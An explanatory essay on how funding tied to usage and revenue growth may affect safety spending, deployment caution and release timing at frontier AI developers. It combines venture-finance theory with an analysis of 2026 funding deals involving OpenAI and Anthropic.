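# How funding tied to usage and revenue growth affects safety investment at AI developers

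## What staged funding and safety investment are

In staged financing, investors give a company money in parts, so that they can stop paying or change the terms as results come in. It is common in venture capital, which is investment in young companies that may grow very fast or fail. Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, also raise money in stages. They spend heavily on computing power and staff long before sales cover the cost, and some of their largest recent funding commitments pay out only when the company meets a commercial or performance target. Such terms may lead a developer to spend less on safety, deploy its models less cautiously or release them sooner than it otherwise would, but without them the developer might not get funded.

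### Rounds, tranches and milestones

A *round* is a separately negotiated sale of shares at a new price. A *tranche* is one part of an investment agreed in advance, which the investor pays on a set date or when the company meets a condition. A *milestone* is an event or measured result that releases a tranche under the contract.

Suppose an investor agrees to put $100 million into a company, with $40 million due on signing and $60 million due once monthly sales reach $5 million. The two payments are tranches of one investment, and the sales target is a milestone. If the company instead sells $40 million of shares now and sells more next year, at whatever price buyers then offer, it has raised two rounds.

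The price determines how much of the company the existing owners give up. If investors value a company at $1 billion before the sale, $100 million buys them about 9 percent of the shares. At a valuation of $500 million, the same sum buys them about 17 percent. So where investors base the valuation on sales, a company has a financial reason to raise its sales figures before a round, even if no contract ties funding to them. *Usage-contingent financing* is funding whose payment, size or price depends on adoption, usage or revenue, either by contract or because investors base the price of the next round on them.

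Fast-growing companies often report *run-rate revenue*, which is a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year. A company that took in $50 million last month has a run-rate of $600 million. If its sales had been growing by 10 percent a month, its actual revenue over the past twelve months would be only about $375 million. Because the run-rate depends entirely on the latest month or quarter, delaying a product launch by a few weeks can change it noticeably.

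### Three parts of safety investment

*Safety investment* here means the money, staff, computing power and time that a developer spends to reduce harm from a model, including by delaying or restricting its release. Each of its three parts requires the developer to give up something different.

Research and testing budgets pay for researchers who study how to make models behave as intended, testers who try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model before outsiders do, and engineers who build filters and monitoring. They also cover computing power, since processors being used to test a model cannot serve customers at the same time.

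*Deployment caution* means limiting who can use a model or what it will do, even though this reduces usage. A developer might open a model only to vetted organisations, have it refuse certain requests, or require a person's approval before it acts on a customer's systems. These limits can require little direct spending, and the developer mainly gives up usage. A filter that blocks harmless requests does not count as deployment caution, because it reduces usage without reducing harm.

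Time before release is the time a developer spends testing and repairing a working model before launching it. A delay caused by a shortage of processors does not count as safety investment.

A developer can increase one part of its safety investment while cutting another. For example, it could double its safety staff but cut their time with each new model from two months to two weeks. Budget figures would then show safety investment rising even though models were tested less before release.

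### Why investors pay in stages

Most new technology companies lose their investors' money, and investors are poor at predicting which ones will not. *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) examined American startups that received their first early-stage venture funding between 1985 and 2009. About 55 percent ended at a loss. Only 6 percent returned more than five times the money invested, and those few produced about half of the total gross return. The paper also compared eventual returns with the scores that partners at one large and successful venture firm gave each company at the time of first investment. The correlation was 0.1, close to no relationship.

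Investors pay for a first step and look at the result before paying for more. *The Structure and Governance of Venture-Capital Organizations* (Sahlman 1990) describes how venture firms invest at fairly well-defined stages. *Flexibility Versus Agency* (Roth 2018) credits Sahlman with the argument that staging gives investors returns like those of an option, which is a right its holder has no duty to use. Here it is the right to stop paying, which economists call the option to abandon.

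A small example shows what the option is worth. A project needs 10 now and 30 later (in millions of dollars, say). With probability 0.3 it will be worth 120, and otherwise it will be worth nothing. An investor who hands over all 40 at the start can expect, on average,

0.3 × 120 − 40 = −4

and would decline. Now suppose that spending the first 10 reveals whether the project will succeed. The investor pays the remaining 30 only after good news, and can expect

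0.3 × (120 − 30) − 10 = 17.

The project and its odds are the same either way. The investor gains 21 on average by saving 30 in the 70 percent of cases where the project would fail.

The figure of −4 depends on the assumption that founders who receive all the money at the start will spend it whatever the first stage shows. If they stopped on bad news and returned the 30, paying upfront would also be worth 17. There are reasons to doubt that they would. Fluck, Garrison and Myers (2005), in *Venture Capital Contracting and Syndication*, argued that a founder is usually happy to keep investing someone else's money while any chance of success remains. Roth treats recovering money from a founder as very costly even when everyone can see that the project should end. Gilson (2002), in *Engineering a Venture Capital Market*, argued that the option to abandon costs the founder who grants it as much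 as it is worth to the investor, so staging creates new value only if it does something more, such as reducing the conflict of interest over whether to continue.

The investment's expected value also depends on how much the investor learns from the first stage. Suppose a good result, which has probability 0.4, raises the chance of success to 0.6, while a bad result lowers it to 0.1. Continuing is worth 42 after a good result (0.6 × 120 − 30) and −18 after a bad one (0.1 × 120 − 30), so the investor continues only after a good result, and the expected value is 0.4 × 42 − 10 = 6.8. If the investor learns nothing from the first stage, the expected value falls back to −4.

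Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2015), in *Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation*, worked through a more extreme case. A startup needs $11 million and has a 1 percent chance of being worth $1 billion, so investing it all at once loses $1 million on average. An early experiment has a 10 percent chance of good news, which would raise the odds of success to 10 percent. Bad news would reduce them to zero. An investor could pay up to $8.9 million for that experiment, plus the $11 million if the news is good, and still break even on average.

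Staging can thus fund work that would otherwise get no money. At an AI developer this includes safety work, because a company that never raises its first stage of funding cannot hire safety researchers. The same arithmetic applies to a single risky safety project. An investor might fund a small trial of a new method for monitoring AI systems and commit the larger sum only if the trial succeeds.

The option is valuable only if whoever holds it decides well. Admati and Pfleiderer (1994), in *Robust Financial Contracting and the Role of Venture Capitalists*, found that without an inside investor, one who knows the company closely, too much money may go into projects that ought to stop. In their model, an inside investor makes the best decision if and only if the investor receives a fixed fraction of the payoff and pays the same fraction of later costs. In the example above, an investor who would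 receive half of the 120 payoff and pay half of the remaining 30 cost continues whenever the chance of success exceeds 25 percent, which is the right threshold for the project as a whole. If the same investor had to pay all of the 30, they would stop at anything below 50 percent. Fluck and colleagues found that the rule works less well when the terms of later funding affect how hard the founder works, because the investor then has a reason to overstate the company's value.

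In this theory, "best" means best for the project's combined financial value. Harm to people outside the company counts only if it costs the company money, for example through lost customers or lawsuits. A decision to continue can therefore be correct by this standard and still be bad for the public.

*Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital* (Gompers, 1995) provides the main early evidence on how investors use staging. It tested the theory on a random sample of 794 venture-backed firms. Investors concentrated on early-stage and high-technology companies, where founders know far more than outsiders do. They checked on companies more often in industries with few tangible assets (buildings and machines that a creditor could sell), high market values relative to the book value of assets, and heavy research spending. Younger firms received smaller amounts of money,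 meant to last for shorter periods. A frontier AI developer resembles these companies in its research spending and in how much of its value lies in future growth. But it is much larger than a typical startup and may rely on expensive data centres, so the pattern only partly applies.

Staging also has disadvantages. Roth points out that a company with plenty of money in the bank can hire more cheaply and deal more easily with suppliers. Staging also creates a hold-up problem, because an existing investor can wait until the company needs more money and then demand a larger share of the company. A founder who expects this has less reason to work hard. In simulations by Fluck and colleagues, the resulting loss was often so large that both sides did better with all the money paid upfront. But when new investors joined the later stage on competitive terms, staging was always better.

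### Conditions fixed in advance and terms renegotiated later

The hold-up problem depends largely on whether the parties agree on the terms of later payments at the start. Bienz and Hirsch (2005), in *The Dynamics of Venture Capital Contracts*, distinguished two forms of staging on this basis. In milestone financing, the first contract specifies exactly what the company must achieve, and the investor must pay if the company achieves it. If the company falls short, it receives nothing further unless the two sides agree on new terms. In round financing, the parties negotiate each new payment when the company needs it.

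*Team Production in Venture Capital Investing* defines staged financing as investing only enough money for the company to reach the next milestone, usually one in the founders' business plan. In round financing, the American practice that Gilson describes, reaching that milestone does not oblige investors to fund the next stage. They negotiate again and can refuse to invest. This gives them informal control, meaning influence that comes from being able to withhold something the company needs, whatever votes or board seats they hold.

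Bienz and Hirsch studied the contracts behind 464 funding rounds in 290 German companies between 1991 and 2004. Investors staged their money in 70 percent of the cases analysed. Of these, 59 percent used rounds alone, 24 percent combined rounds with milestones, and 17 percent used milestones alone. The figure for rounds may be too high because Bienz and Hirsch counted every later round, including some that nobody had planned at the start. Contracts relying on milestones alone rose from 7 percent of staged cases before 1998 to 24 percent after 2000. In the published version of the paper, Bienz and Hirsch (2011) reported that contracts set out future funding more completely when a company had no suitable alternative source of money. One would expect this if milestones protect companies with little bargaining power.

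The type of milestone changed with the company's age. Contracts with companies starting product development tended to use product milestones, such as a finished prototype. Financial milestones, such as a minimum level of sales, were more common once a company had customers it could name as references. Sales milestones therefore tend to appear once a company has users, which is also when caution about deployment begins to cost it revenue.

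The two forms create different pressures. Under a sales milestone, the company receives a tranche when sales reach a threshold, and further sales release no more of it. Before a funding round, any increase in sales may get the company a better price, but investors can also consider things no contract lists, such as its safety record. Either form can encourage window dressing, which means spending money or effort to improve a reported measure without improving the underlying business.

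### The argument in five premises

The argument that usage-contingent financing reduces safety investment can be set out as follows:

1. Some of an AI developer's funding, or the price of that funding, depends on measured usage or revenue.
2. The developer needs that funding.
3. The measure does not register safety work.
4. Safety work lowers or delays measured usage.
5. Reputation, liability and governance do not offset this.

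If all five hold, the developer invests less in safety than it would without the condition.

Each premise can be more or less true. The second is weak for a developer with ample income or several willing investors. The third fits run-rate revenue well, because $50 million of monthly sales counts the same whether the developer tested its model for one week or ten. The fourth applies more to deployment caution and time before release than to research budgets, which reduce usage only by taking staff and computing power from products. Some safety work may increase usage if customers prefer reliable models. As for the fifth, a harmful release can drive customers away or lead to lawsuits, and some developers are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose.

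The conclusion compares a developer that has conditional funding with the same developer given the same amount unconditionally. In the worked example, no investor would provide the unconditional funding, because investing 40 at the start has an expected loss of 4. Conditional funding could therefore lead a developer to spend less on safety than unconditional funding would, but more than it could have spent with no funding. The comparison with unconditional funding is the relevant one for a board choosing between two offers of the same size. A government considering restrictions on such terms would also need to assess which developers could raise money without them.

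## Which AI funding depends on usage or revenue

In 2026 Amazon and Google made three commitments to pay AI developers later if certain conditions are met. Two are Amazon's, for $35 billion to OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and up to $20 billion to Anthropic, which makes Claude. The third is Google's, for $30 billion to Anthropic. Public documents link only Google's commitment to revenue. Amazon's payment to Anthropic depends on how much computing capacity Amazon delivers, and the companies have not disclosed the main condition on Amazon's payment to OpenAI.

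Premise 1 therefore holds for only some contracts. Whatever the contract terms, it can also hold if the price of the next funding round depends on usage or revenue.

### Amazon's $50 billion for OpenAI

Amazon and OpenAI announced their agreement on 27 February 2026. The technology news site GeekWire worked out from US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) filings that Amazon would buy $15 billion of OpenAI shares by 31 March and another $35 billion later. The purchase was part of a $110 billion round in which SoftBank and Nvidia invested $30 billion each.

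Amazon could buy the remaining $35 billion of shares at any time, and would have to buy them if either of two events occurred. One was a "Mandatory Funding Event", after which Amazon had five business days to buy all the remaining shares. The companies redacted the definition of this event in the published contract.

The other was a stock-market listing. OpenAI could notify Amazon once it had confidentially submitted its listing documents to the SEC. Amazon would then have to buy every remaining share within four weeks of the notice, or within five business days of OpenAI publishing the documents, whichever came later. The obligation would lapse at the end of 2028, or earlier if a separate agreement between the two companies to work together on products ended. They have not published that agreement, so outsiders cannot tell what would end it.

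Two days before the announcement, Reuters cited a report by the news site The Information that the $35 billion might depend on OpenAI either going public or achieving artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined point at which AI can match human reasoning across most tasks. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and Amazon and OpenAI were still negotiating. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." His remark does not rule out the reported AGI term, although GeekWire took it as a signal that AGI was not the secret milestone. Altman was talking about deals that stop at AGI, whereas under the reported term, reaching AGI would have required Amazon to pay.

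An AGI milestone would work much like a revenue target if the contract defined AGI by earnings. A definition based on test results would instead reward OpenAI for building a more capable model, whether or not anyone used it.

Amazon had paid its full $50 billion investment in OpenAI by the end of July 2026. According to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*, it invested $15 billion in the first quarter, $13.7 billion in the second, and $21.3 billion after 30 June. OpenAI had not listed, and Amazon did not explain why it had paid. The listing clause is unlikely to have forced the payments, because its deadline could not arrive until OpenAI's listing documents were public, and OpenAI had said on 8 June that it had submitted them confidentially.

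The two likely remaining explanations are that OpenAI reached the secret milestone or that Amazon used its right to buy early. The split between quarters is weak evidence for an early purchase. Reaching the milestone would have required Amazon to buy all the remaining shares within five business days, but those days could have run across the end of June.

PYMNTS also noted that ChatGPT was approaching one billion weekly users in late July, seven months later than OpenAI had projected. OpenAI still received the full $50 billion. If the milestone was one billion weekly users on the original schedule, OpenAI lost no funding by missing it. The milestone may instead have been a revenue target or a lower user target. Whatever the condition was, it could have put pressure on OpenAI for about five months at most, from the signing in February to the last payment.

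### Amazon's capacity milestones and Google's revenue targets

On 20 April 2026, Amazon announced that it would invest $5 billion in Anthropic immediately and up to $20 billion more "tied to certain commercial milestones". According to Amazon's quarterly report to the SEC, as quoted in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), the $20 billion becomes available as Amazon reaches "certain delivery milestones of compute capacity". Most readers would take the announcement's wording to mean sales targets instead. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, also interprets the filing as tying the money to compute delivery.

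So the milestones are steps in Amazon's own delivery of data-centre capacity, and Anthropic cannot reach them by selling more subscriptions. Anthropic's S-1, the registration statement required for a US listing, also supports this. Anthropic filed it on 26 October 2026 with many of its financing contracts attached. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that units of capacity determine when Amazon's money becomes available, but Anthropic blacked out the number of units.

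Anthropic can draw this money by issuing convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares, or by issuing ordinary shares once it has listed. The arrangement ends 30 months after a listing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026) sets out what Amazon had paid by 30 June 2026:

- $8 billion in convertible notes between 2023 and 2025
- $5 billion for shares of the class that Anthropic first sold in February 2026, known as Series G
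- $5 billion for shares in the round that Anthropic announced in May, known as Series H.

Amazon invested the last $5 billion by using its option to take part in Anthropic's later share sales. This reduced the conditional funding still available from $20 billion to $15 billion, so a quarter of the $20 billion arrived without depending on a delivery milestone.

Capacity is loosely connected to usage, because Anthropic has to pay for what Amazon delivers, under a commitment to spend at least $110 billion over ten years, and will need sales to do so. But neither a weak sales month nor a decision to test a model for longer before releasing it would hold back any of Amazon's money.

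Google's agreement followed on 24 April. Google would invest $10 billion in cash immediately and another $30 billion if Anthropic met performance targets, according to Bloomberg's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026). Rijo reports that the contracts attached to the S-1 allow Google to tie the $30 billion to revenue targets. Among the large AI deals, this is the clearest case of funding explicitly tied to usage.

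How much pressure the targets create is harder to judge, because Anthropic blacked them out. The deadline and the way the contract measures revenue would both matter. For example, a single launch could do more to meet a target based on run-rate revenue than one based on a full year's sales. The size of the target matters even more. Anthropic's stated run-rate passed $30 billion in early April and $47 billion in May. If the contract set a target of $40 billion, Anthropic passed it within weeks, and it has had no effect on decisions since. A target of $150 billion could affect decisions for years. Rijo writes only that Google "can" tie the money to targets, so it is also unclear whether Google must apply them.

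Anthropic's S-1 describes a March 2026 agreement that lets Google buy up to $10 billion of shares at the price Anthropic sets for its listing. Each dollar Google spends this way reduces a separate Google financing arrangement by a dollar. If that is the $30 billion arrangement, as seems likely, Google could provide up to a third of the conditional money through the listing, regardless of Anthropic's revenue. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google's $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026) found no sign in Anthropic's filing of 2 November that Google had used the option.

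Neither investor can rely on votes to influence Anthropic. Amazon's preferred shares carry no votes, and Google's option is for Class N shares, which, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), also generally carry no votes and belong mainly to strategic business partners. Rijo reports a 12 percent cap on Amazon's stake, and Fortune (2026) reports a 15 percent cap on Google's. A right to withhold $30 billion gives an investor without votes substantial informal control.

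Google can also influence whether Anthropic meets the targets. Anthropic sells Claude through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and such marketplaces produced 48 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026. If a target is based on revenue, a cloud company can help Anthropic reach it by promoting Claude to its own customers.

### Why the same round has two valuations

Amazon and Google both made their April purchases at a valuation of $350 billion, although Anthropic had announced a valuation of $380 billion in February. The lower figure is the *pre-money* valuation, which investors agreed on in February before putting in $30 billion, and the higher one is the *post-money* valuation, which includes that investment. The February investors received 30 ÷ 380, or about 7.9 percent, of the company.

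Bloomberg's *Amazon to Invest an Additional $5 Billion in Anthropic* (2026) concluded that Amazon had obtained better terms than other recent investors. Amazon bought at the same $350 billion valuation as the February investors, so the conclusion holds only for investors who, according to Bloomberg, had since offered to buy at more than $800 billion. Amazon and Google bought at less than half that valuation, most likely because they were also supplying computing capacity that Anthropic needed.

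### Money released by other events

Some of the largest funding commitments depend on equipment. On 31 March 2026 the chip company Broadcom agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes from Anthropic in place of quarterly rent on leased chips. Anthropic receives no cash from this arrangement. According to Rijo, the notes normally carry 9 percent interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt each quarter, so $1 billion of notes grows to about $1.093 billion after a year. Anthropic gets more of this financing when it owes more rent, whether it uses the chips to serve customers or to test models.

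OpenAI made three agreements in 2025 that depended on other kinds of conditions. SoftBank agreed to invest up to $40 billion but could cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI did not complete a corporate restructuring by the end of the year. OpenAI completed it in October. Nvidia signed a letter of intent, which is not a final contract, to invest up to $100 billion in steps as OpenAI brought each gigawatt of Nvidia's systems into service. (A large nuclear plant produces about one gigawatt.) AMD, another chipmaker, gave OpenAI warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, for up to 160 million AMD shares. OpenAI earns the warrants by buying large quantities of AMD's processors, and they also depend on AMD's share price and on technical and commercial milestones.

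SoftBank's 2025 funding terms set a deadline for OpenAI to change its structure and were not directly tied to sales. A funding condition can therefore push a developer to act quickly on something other than its products.

SoftBank and Nvidia appear to have used simpler terms in OpenAI's February 2026 round. Reuters, again citing The Information, reported that each planned to pay its $30 billion in three instalments over the year. The report mentioned no conditions. If those are the full terms, OpenAI receives the money on the agreed dates even if it delays a model or loses users.

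In November 2025, Microsoft committed up to $5 billion to Anthropic, and Nvidia committed up to $10 billion. Anthropic received part of this in its February round. AllMind's summary of Anthropic's announcement includes no condition that determines the final amounts, though "up to" suggests there is one.

| Commitment | Later or conditional part | What releases it | Usage or revenue? |
|---|---|---|---|
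| Google to Anthropic, April 2026 | $30 billion | Revenue targets, amounts undisclosed | Yes |
| Amazon to OpenAI, February 2026 | $35 billion, now paid | Secret milestone, a listing, or Amazon's own choice | Undisclosed |
| Microsoft and Nvidia to Anthropic, November 2025 | Up to $15 billion, partly paid | No published condition | Undisclosed |
| AMD to OpenAI, October 2025 | Warrants for 160 million AMD shares | Processor purchases, AMD's share price, technical and commercial milestones | Possibly in part |
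| Amazon to Anthropic, April 2026 | Up to $20 billion | Capacity that Amazon delivers | No |
| Broadcom to Anthropic, March 2026 | Up to $42 billion in notes | Rent due on leased chips | No |
| Nvidia to OpenAI, September 2025 (letter of intent) | Up to $100 billion | Capacity in service | No |
| SoftBank to OpenAI, 2025 | $20 billion of $40 billion | Corporate restructuring | No |
| SoftBank and Nvidia to OpenAI, February 2026 | $30 billion each | Dates, as reported | No |

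About 35 percent of the $85 billion that Amazon and Google conditionally promised in 2026 depends on revenue targets. Another 24 percent depends on capacity, and the remaining 41 percent is money for OpenAI that depends on an undisclosed milestone. If that milestone concerned revenue, the share tied to revenue would be 76 percent.

Announcements are a poor guide to whether funding depends on usage or revenue. Amazon's "commercial milestones" were deliveries of capacity, while the "performance targets" in Google's agreement involved revenue.

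### How growth affects the price of the next round

Usage-contingent financing takes an implicit form when growth affects the share price in the next round without any written milestone. AllMind lists the run-rate revenue that Anthropic published alongside its recent rounds:

| Round | Amount raised | Valuation after the round | Run-rate revenue | Valuation ÷ run-rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | Over $5 billion | About 37 |
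| February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | $14 billion | 27 |
| May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | $47 billion | 21 |

Anthropic's valuation rose with its run-rate, though more slowly. Between February and May, the run-rate grew about 3.4-fold and the valuation about 2.5-fold. Three rounds at one company are too few to establish how much of the increase was due to revenue, since investors may also have become more optimistic about AI in general. But the higher valuation let Anthropic raise money by selling a much smaller share of the company. In May, it sold 6.7 percent for $65 billion. If it had still been worth $380 billion before the new money, it would have had to sell about 15 percent (65 ÷ 445) to raise the same amount.

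The announcements of these rounds also emphasize growth. GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund and a lead investor in February, published a statement that Anthropic's run-rate had grown more than tenfold in each of the previous three years. In the May announcement, which GIC (2026) also published, the founder of the investment firm Altimeter Capital pointed to "large-scale adoption" of Claude. Such statements are promotional and may not reflect how investors set a price. They also mention qualities other than growth. In February, a GIC executive praised Anthropic for its standard of "safety, performance, and scale".

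Missing a funding milestone can cost a developer far more than growing slightly more slowly before a round. Suppose that in May Anthropic's run-rate had been $46 billion instead of $47 billion, perhaps because it had released a product late, and that investors had still paid 20.5 times run-rate. The valuation after the round would have been about $944 billion. Anthropic would still have raised $65 billion but would have sold 6.9 percent of itself instead of 6.7 percent. Under a contract with a revenue threshold of $47 billion, the same shortfall could have delayed an entire tranche.

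The shortfall would have affected the existing owners more than the company. Their shares would have been worth about $879 billion after the round instead of $900 billion. Founders, employees who own shares, and earlier investors therefore have their own reason to care about growth before a round, even when the company can raise all the money it wants. AllMind quotes a filing in which Amazon raised the recorded value of its Anthropic preferred stock by about $50.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026 because of price changes in Anthropic's funding rounds. Amazon had invested $18 billion in total.

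This calculation assumes that investors would have bought at the lower price. If growth slows so much that they doubt the company's prospects, they may not buy at all, and the implicit form can then cut off funding as completely as a missed milestone.

However, the price investors pay does not always follow recent growth. Anthropic's run-rate roughly doubled between February and early April 2026, and the valuation in outside offers rose from $380 billion to more than $800 billion. But the largest investors that April, Amazon and Google, still paid the February price. Sales are also a poor explanation for why valuations differ between companies. capefearadvisors report that OpenAI's 2025 revenue was $13.07 billion. Its February 2026 round valued it at $840 billion including the new money, about 64 times that revenue. Anthropic's valuation that month was 27 times its run-rate. The two ratios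 are not fully comparable, because one uses a full year's revenue and the other a run-rate, but investors in OpenAI were clearly paying for more than its recent sales.

A stock-market listing makes the implicit form almost continuous. A private company gets a new price when it sells shares, perhaps every few months, while a listed company gets one every trading day and publishes its revenue every quarter. Anthropic's estimated value responded to quarterly revenue even before it listed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, 45 percent more than in the previous quarter, which he considered disappointing by Anthropic's standards. Bettors on prediction markets lowered their estimate of the company's value by about 4 percent on the news, and he thought the fall would have been larger if they had not already known the quarter was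 difficult.

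## How much AI developers depend on the next payment

An investor can influence a company by withholding money only if the company needs the money. Premise 2, that the developer needs the conditional funding, is currently weak for Anthropic, which reported about $131 billion in cash in its S-1 and raised another $79 billion by listing its shares in November 2026. But Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing, and can pay that only if its revenue keeps growing or investors provide more money. The premise is stronger for OpenAI, which lost far more per dollar of sales than Anthropic in early 2026, and probably strongest for smaller developers, because investors compete less for their shares.

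### How withholding money can override formal control

In the law-review article *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, Weiss argues that staged financing gives investors informal control that can override formal safeguards such as board seats. An investor's leverage grows as a startup spends its cash. A startup with $120 million that spends $10 million a month more than it earns can last a year. If its main investor negotiates for nine months and then declines to invest, the startup has three months to find another. Weiss suggests that an investor could use this leverage to demand the early release of a potentially unsafe product, but he cites no case in which this happened.

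An existing investor's refusal to provide more money also deters other investors, because the existing investor knows the company better than they do. Suppose outsiders think a startup has a 50 percent chance of being sound, and they know that its investors continue funding 90 percent of sound companies and 30 percent of unsound ones. After a refusal, that chance falls to 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.35), or 12.5 percent. A refusal caused by a dispute over safety is little evidence about the startup's prospects, but outsiders may be unable to confirm the reason. A refusal is weaker evidence when the company publishes detailed accounts, as Anthropic now does.

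Weiss uses a small model to show that even directors who care only about the public good may give in to an investor's threat. In the model, their startup has one product, and adding a safety feature would raise the product's net value to society by 10 but make it somewhat less profitable. The investor threatens to withhold money, which would close the startup, unless it releases the product immediately without the feature.

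| Value without feature | Value with feature | Directors' choice without the threat | Directors' choice under the threat | Loss to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | −5 | Release nothing | Release nothing | 0 |
| −5 | 5 | Release with feature | Release nothing | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | Release with feature | Release without feature | 10 |

In the last case, the directors release the less safe product because it is still worth 5 to society, while closing the startup is worth nothing.

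The model assumes that nobody else would fund the startup. If the directors instead have some chance of finding another investor who would let them build the feature, refusing the demand in the last case is worth 15 times that chance, so they should refuse if the chance exceeds one in three. If the product were worth 90 without the feature and 100 with it, they should refuse only if the chance exceeded 90 percent. Directors who believe their product will greatly benefit the world are therefore easier to pressure.

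The threat also works only if the directors believe it. An investor that closes the startup loses its investment, and in Weiss's example the product could still be profitable with the feature. Such an investor would follow through only if it had a better use for the money or wanted a reputation for carrying out threats.

### OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023

Weiss's main example of informal control at an AI developer is the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman from OpenAI. The board of the nonprofit that then controlled OpenAI had the legal power to dismiss him. On 17 November 2023, the board announced that it had removed Altman as chief executive and director.

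After OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman, investors pressed it to reinstate him, and some considered writing down the value of their OpenAI holdings to zero. Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI with money and computing power, announced that Altman would join it to lead a new AI team. Almost all of OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to quit unless he returned. Five days after removing him, the board reversed its decision, and three of the four directors who had supported the removal lost their seats. In a later lawsuit, Elon Musk alleged that Altman had picked the new directors and that Microsoft had approved them.

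The crisis is good evidence that legal control of a company may not be enough to govern it. It is much weaker evidence about funding, because investors, Microsoft and employees all applied pressure in the same few days. The employees' threat to leave might have been enough by itself, because no amount of cash would have let OpenAI replace nearly all its staff at once. Microsoft's offer of jobs made that threat more believable, and it could have done so even if OpenAI had already received all the money it needed. Writing down an investment records an expected loss but takes no money from the company.

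The board's stated reason for firing Altman was that he had not been consistently candid with it, and Weiss reports no investor demanding that OpenAI launch a product sooner. Money may still have mattered indirectly, because employees had a financial interest in the company's success. Isolating the effect of funding would require a similar dispute at a company with years of cash, or one where the staff had no plans to leave. Weiss declines to generalise from OpenAI and Anthropic, because two companies are too small a sample.

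Weiss also notes that people other than investors can have informal control. A founder whom investors consider irreplaceable could threaten to leave over a safety policy, and this could endanger the company as much as a threat to withhold money. A person with informal control can therefore use it to protect safety work.

### Competition among investors

An investor's threat to withhold money is weak if others want to take its place. Goodwin's *When Everyone Wants In*, an article by a law firm that works on venture deals, describes intense competition for shares in a small number of AI companies. Private investment funds worldwide held $4.63 trillion of uninvested money in mid-2025, and many of them had limited time left to invest it. The founders of the most sought-after companies have used this to obtain unusual terms, including:

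- control of the board that continues even after a founder stops working at the company
- shares with ten votes each
- vetoes over future financing and over hiring and firing executives
- limits on investors' own vetoes.

These terms show that the founders have bargaining power, but most of the terms would not help a company that ran out of cash. A founder with ten votes per share still has to persuade someone to invest. Some companies in the article reduce their dependence directly by negotiating two rounds at once and fixing a higher price for the second in the first contract, so investors have less opportunity to demand new terms later.

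Goodwin stresses that such deals are confined to a narrow part of the market and that terms elsewhere still usually favour investors. According to Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital*, OpenAI and Anthropic received over 60 percent of all venture money committed to US startups, across all industries, in the first half of 2026. A smaller AI developer is thus much closer to Weiss's example, with few alternatives if its main investor refuses to keep funding it.

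Even the largest developers might not be able to replace a very large commitment, although investors compete to fund them. Few funds could take over Google's conditional $30 billion commitment, though many could buy $100 million of shares. A stock-market listing eases this problem because a company can then raise a large sum from thousands of buyers.

### Cash, losses and computing commitments

Anthropic has little immediate need for money. The table combines Mowshowitz's reading of the October S-1 with figures from the company's share sale and its amended filing of 2 November.

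| Anthropic's finances | Amount |
|---|---|
| Capital raised before the listing | About $141 billion |
| Cash on hand in the S-1 | About $131 billion |
| Cash flow, first half of 2026 | +$3.9 billion |
| Raised by the company in the listing, before fees | $79.4 billion |
| Purchase commitments and leases | About $895.4 billion |
| Part expected to be paid by 30 September 2027 | $69.8 billion |
| Part that is conditional or that a party can end | About $213.8 billion |

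Williams (2026) found in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* that, apart from banks, only Google and Berkshire Hathaway had larger cash reserves than Anthropic at the end of June. This supports the $131 billion figure. Most of the money was new, because Anthropic had raised $95 billion in its February and May rounds alone. A year earlier, Anthropic would have been much more vulnerable if an investor had refused to fund it.

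Mowshowitz put Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, but the total in the amended filing is higher. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic has signed about $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. About a quarter of this is conditional or subject to termination rights, for example because a supplier must first obtain financing or permits, which leaves about $682 billion without such conditions.

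The first year of payments looks manageable. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) estimates that Anthropic's revenue over the next four quarters would be $81.7 billion if growth slows and $193.6 billion if growth continues at the third quarter's pace. The $69.8 billion due would take 85 percent of the lower figure or 36 percent of the higher.

If revenue instead stayed at its third-quarter level of $16.96 billion, Anthropic would take in about $67.8 billion over the year, slightly less than the payments due. Its other costs ran at about $5.7 billion a quarter, excluding a large non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. The shortfall would be roughly $25 billion for the year. Anthropic's cash and the money from its listing total about $210 billion, so it could cover that shortfall without raising more.

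The commitments are harder to meet in later years, because more than $800 billion of them falls due after September 2027. Williams concluded that Anthropic's annual revenue must grow to hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup its computing spending. Anthropic also says in its S-1, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*).

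Anthropic's customers have promised it much less than it has promised its cloud suppliers. About 80 percent of its first-half revenue came from businesses that pay according to use, and many can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. But Anthropic must pay much of its computing bill whether or not it uses the capacity. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists minimum payments of $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, although Anthropic pays only as each supplier delivers the capacity.

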